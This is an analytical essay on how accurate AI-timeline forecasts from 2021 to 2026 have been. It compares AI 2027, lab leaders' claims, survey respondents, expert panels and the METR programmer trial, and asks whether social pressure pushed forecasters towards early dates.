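Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a community changing its mind twice. In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's first reasoning models made short timelines popular. Enthusiasts hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make AI good at messier jobs. By the second half of 2025 it was clear that the new models were much better at mathematics but still couldn't reliably book a flight. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his timeline. Wiblin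 doesn't name him, and we can't tell whether he told his colleagues.

Some people also lengthened their timelines because of cost. Wiblin reported in January 2026 that more than two thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from giving them longer to think, which costs money every time someone asks a question. By July he had partly withdrawn this argument, because a Redwood Research analysis had found that the cost of AI completing a task stayed at around 3% of the cost of hiring a person, even as the tasks grew longer. Their reason for lengthening looked much weaker after six months, so any social pressure they felt against lengthening had not made them wait for solid evidence.

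The second change came with Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025, when programmers found they could leave an AI agent to do substantial projects alone. Wiblin had just explained why everyone was gloomy, and he called that explanation perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he shortened his timeline by about a year and thought this was typical of the people he read.

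Measured AI progress was steadier than opinion. Wiblin's preferred indicator, an index that Epoch AI compiles from about 40 benchmarks, began rising faster in September 2024 and kept that pace through both changes of opinion. People who followed the same podcasts and posts may have changed their views together partly because others were changing theirs. In late 2025, such herding would have been towards longer timelines.

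### What lengthening cost

Nobody visibly punished Kokotajlo or Lifland for lengthening their timelines, but press coverage of the change caused trouble. The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project complained that some of these articles implied the team had been confident of AGI in 2027, and that some compared the year Kokotajlo once thought most likely with his new median. Several also mistook Lifland's settings on the project's website for Kokotajlo's.

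This embarrassment came from having published an early date. A forecaster who feared such headlines would have reason to publish a later date from the start, or to avoid changing an early one. Kokotajlo kept his audience, since the AI Futures Project reported that he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. But both men were famous by then and ran their own organisation, so their experience doesn't show what would happen to a junior researcher who did the same.

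### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates coding in early 2027 and then speeds up AI research until it produces superintelligence by the end of the year. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when they began, and that its announcement was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, about three years later than in the story, so 2027 was never a median that all the authors shared.

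In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in its AI 2027 scenario. One large miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

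In the story, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The authors got 65% by averaging categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Their grade for coding time horizons, the length of task AI can complete, was 1.04 times the expected pace when measured against their model's central path, but 0.66 times when measured against a graph they had published with an error in it.

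By August 2026 they put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The two grades aren't directly comparable, because they had removed several old predictions from the second, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that had done so badly. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the time they wrote the scenario. One of them said in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that the low mark for this item came mostly from that correction and only partly from slow growth.

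Their biggest error was about public attention to AI, which rose much faster in the scenario than in polls. The authors objected that AI seemed to be getting much more attention than a year earlier. A reader replied that they were hearing disproportionately from people who get excited about AI, and one author agreed that, without other evidence, readers should trust the poll over his impression. A forecaster surrounded by such people could overestimate the public's interest even if no one pressured him to.

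Overall, events came later than the AI 2027 scenario forecast, as the pressure hypothesis predicts. The scenario's lead author, Kokotajlo, had erred in both directions in his 2021 forecast of the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of his misses. He expected US limits on chip exports in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not happen.

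The *AI 2027* forecasting team also included a dissenter, FutureSearch. Its *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) recalls that the company co-wrote the timeline forecast but predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the others thought. FutureSearch argued that labs might prefer selling products to racing for AGI. In October 2025 it judged that only Anthropic was focusing heavily on using AI to speed up its own research, and counted this as slight evidence for its view. It also conceded that the others would have been closer if a takeoff came in 2029 or 2032. The team published the longer forecast beside the shorter ones, which suggests that it did not treat long forecasts as shameful.

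### Dates from the labs

Lab leaders' forecasts have more clearly been too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In mid-2026 Anthropic's figure for its own code was 80%, according to Wiblin. Amodei was at least nine months early if he meant only Anthropic's code, and further off if he meant all code. But a forecast that AI would be writing 20% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026 would have been a much larger mistake in the other direction.

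Anthropic's forecast of AGI by early 2027 hasn't reached its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects the forecast to be clearly wrong by mid-2027. It also notes that Anthropic has been unclear about its confidence. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while other statements sound more tentative. If AGI doesn't arrive by early 2027, the company can call the forecast a bad one or a reasonable guess at a less likely outcome, depending on which statement people remember.

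Redwood expected that in early 2027 AI would usually succeed at research-engineering tasks that would take a skilled person a full day. By mid-2026, the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours on METR's tests. Critics of very short timelines can also underestimate progress, but this comparison doesn't show that Redwood did, because METR's tests contain tidier problems than the work inside a lab.

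*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of named forecasts, found other forecasts that were too early. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the review marked "mostly false". Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that HOC would have AGI, by his own definition, by the end of the year. Neither happened. But people remember bold claims, and few collect lab employees' more modest forecasts that next year's model would be somewhat better.

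### A contest with 421 entrants

A fairer test is to ask many people the same questions before anyone knows the answers. The AI Digest survey did this for 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results. Most of the 421 respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. These opinions were close to those of the communities accused of conformity, though not all respondents were lab staff or safety researchers.

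The forecasters' median predictions for benchmarks were good. They were almost exactly right about difficult mathematics (40% on FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7%) and open-ended machine-learning tasks. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on tests of cybersecurity and computer use. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

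Epoch AI then compared people who expected such machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. On the benchmark questions, the first group scored −0.014 on average and the second scored +0.059. Higher is better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time. People with shorter timelines tended to make bolder benchmark forecasts, but they did not score measurably worse.

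These errors are more informative than an average score because pressure towards early dates would push all of a person's forecasts towards more progress, while good information would bring them closer to the truth from either side. The respondents erred in both directions, which looks more like ordinary uncertainty than pressure. But if people would otherwise expect too little progress, pressure could cancel part of that error and leave a similar pattern.

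A writer at Planned Obsolescence who entered the same survey was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Insiders usually accuse themselves of the opposite, expecting AI to be useful sooner than it is. The respondents as a group were also overconfident about revenue. They could give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of their revenue ranges did.

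### How outsiders did

Outsiders have usually underestimated AI progress. The 169 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament answered 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about every technology.

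The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that occurred on three AI benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, respectively. Superforecasters gave even lower probabilities. In July 2022, Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had also "badly underestimated" progress on the mathematics and general knowledge benchmarks, and he moved his AGI median ten years earlier.

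The institute's later expert panel also forecast slower progress than occurred. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

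A reader cautioned that the 33% came from a set of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and 14% would have meant about two, so the five-year error, though real, came from a difference of about three programming problems. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had already solved three different ones.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a spring 2026 survey on how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median. If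 the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will be about 12 hours by the end of December, more than three times the experts' median.

Some people with contacts at the labs have also underestimated AI. Paul Christiano, one of the people forum users followed most in 2022, thinks his forecasts were too slow. In March 2026 he wrote that events were "around the 90th percentile" of his 2021 timelines, apparently meaning that AI had moved about as fast as in the fastest tenth of the futures he had imagined.

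### The trial that surprised everyone

In METR's best-known experiment, people overestimated how much AI would speed up programming. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Economists predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time by 39%, machine-learning experts said 38% and the programmers said 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even afterwards, the programmers thought it had saved them about 20%.

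The economists owned no lab shares and didn't live with people who expected AGI in 2028, yet their forecasts were as wrong as the machine-learning experts'. People can therefore be too optimistic about a new tool without the influence of a frontier lab. People in AI safety also took the result into account, since Lifland lengthened his timeline that month and listed the slowdown as a reason.

METR's follow-up found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought those figures were too low. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes developers keeping work out of the study because they expected AI to speed it up. Developers with the most faith in AI, who may also have had the most to gain from it, were the least willing to work without it. Many were also running several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

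Anthropic staff reported much larger gains. In one survey of technical employees, the median reported coding speed-up was 2 times, and in another, in April 2026, the average was 4 times. Kokotajlo assumed that staff overestimated their gains, but argued that he could still measure growth if the bias stayed constant. His caution is reasonable, because the METR programmers misjudged their own speed even without pressure to please an employer.

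The table lists some of these forecasts. "Too early" means the forecaster expected more progress by the stated date than had occurred, and "too late" means the forecaster expected less.

| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 74.5% | Too early |
| $18 billion annualised revenue for the leading lab in 2025 | *AI 2027* | About $20 billion | Slightly too late |
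| AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Amodei | 80% of Anthropic's own code in mid-2026 | Too early |
| AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | Musk | Mostly false | Too early |
| 88% on SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | Median of the 421 respondents | 80.9% | Too early |
| 62% on a cybersecurity benchmark by end of 2025 | The same | 82% | Too late |
| $16 billion combined revenue for three labs by end of 2025 | The same | $30.4 billion | Too late |
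| 21.4% chance of the mathematics result that occurred by mid-2025 | Subject experts in the 2022 tournament | It occurred | Too late |
| 14% on hard programming problems in 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | At least 33% | Too late |
| 3.4-hour tasks at 80% reliability by end of 2026 | The same panel | 3 hours 6 minutes by May | Not yet due, probably too late |
| AI cuts programmers' time by 38–39% | Economists and machine-learning experts | 19% slower | Too early |

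Lab leaders' forecasts are mostly in the "too early" rows and the institute's panels' forecasts are mostly in the "too late" rows, with the survey respondents' in between. Social pressure would produce that order, but so would leaders wanting to raise money or outsiders paying too little attention.

### Why five benchmarks count for about one

The table has fewer independent tests than rows. The same models set the records on most AI benchmarks, so someone who underestimated the next model would get several benchmarks wrong at once. If a forecaster's errors on five benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, the average of the five is as informative as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 unrelated questions. Having hundreds of forecasters doesn't solve this, because they all answered the same questions about the same year.

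A single release can also change which group of forecasters looks more accurate. During the 2025 survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was well below the eventual result among people who responded before the announcement, and somewhat too high among those who responded later. A respondent's score therefore depended partly on when they answered.

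Some forecasts may be impossible to score. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead said that their dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowing it down. That is a sensible thing to forecast, but if governments intervene, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right. The team had not been clear about this before, so its earlier forecasts are also harder to score.

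Benchmark scores also can't show whether AGI will arrive in 2031 or 2045. Epoch AI explains that Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines are more than a decade apart, differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. Both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree. Kokotajlo's date depends on what happens after AI automates coding, which no resolved question has tested yet. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the 2026 edition of the survey, which covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The research speed-up is the most relevant of these to the disagreement, but also the hardest to measure.

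Even perfect accuracy would not show how someone reached a forecast. A newcomer who copied the survey's median for FrontierMath for fear of looking foolish would have written 40% and been within a percentage point of the result. A colleague who worked the problem out alone, as one Epoch AI researcher did in May 2025, might have expected the benchmark score to pass 50% by the end of the year and been wrong.
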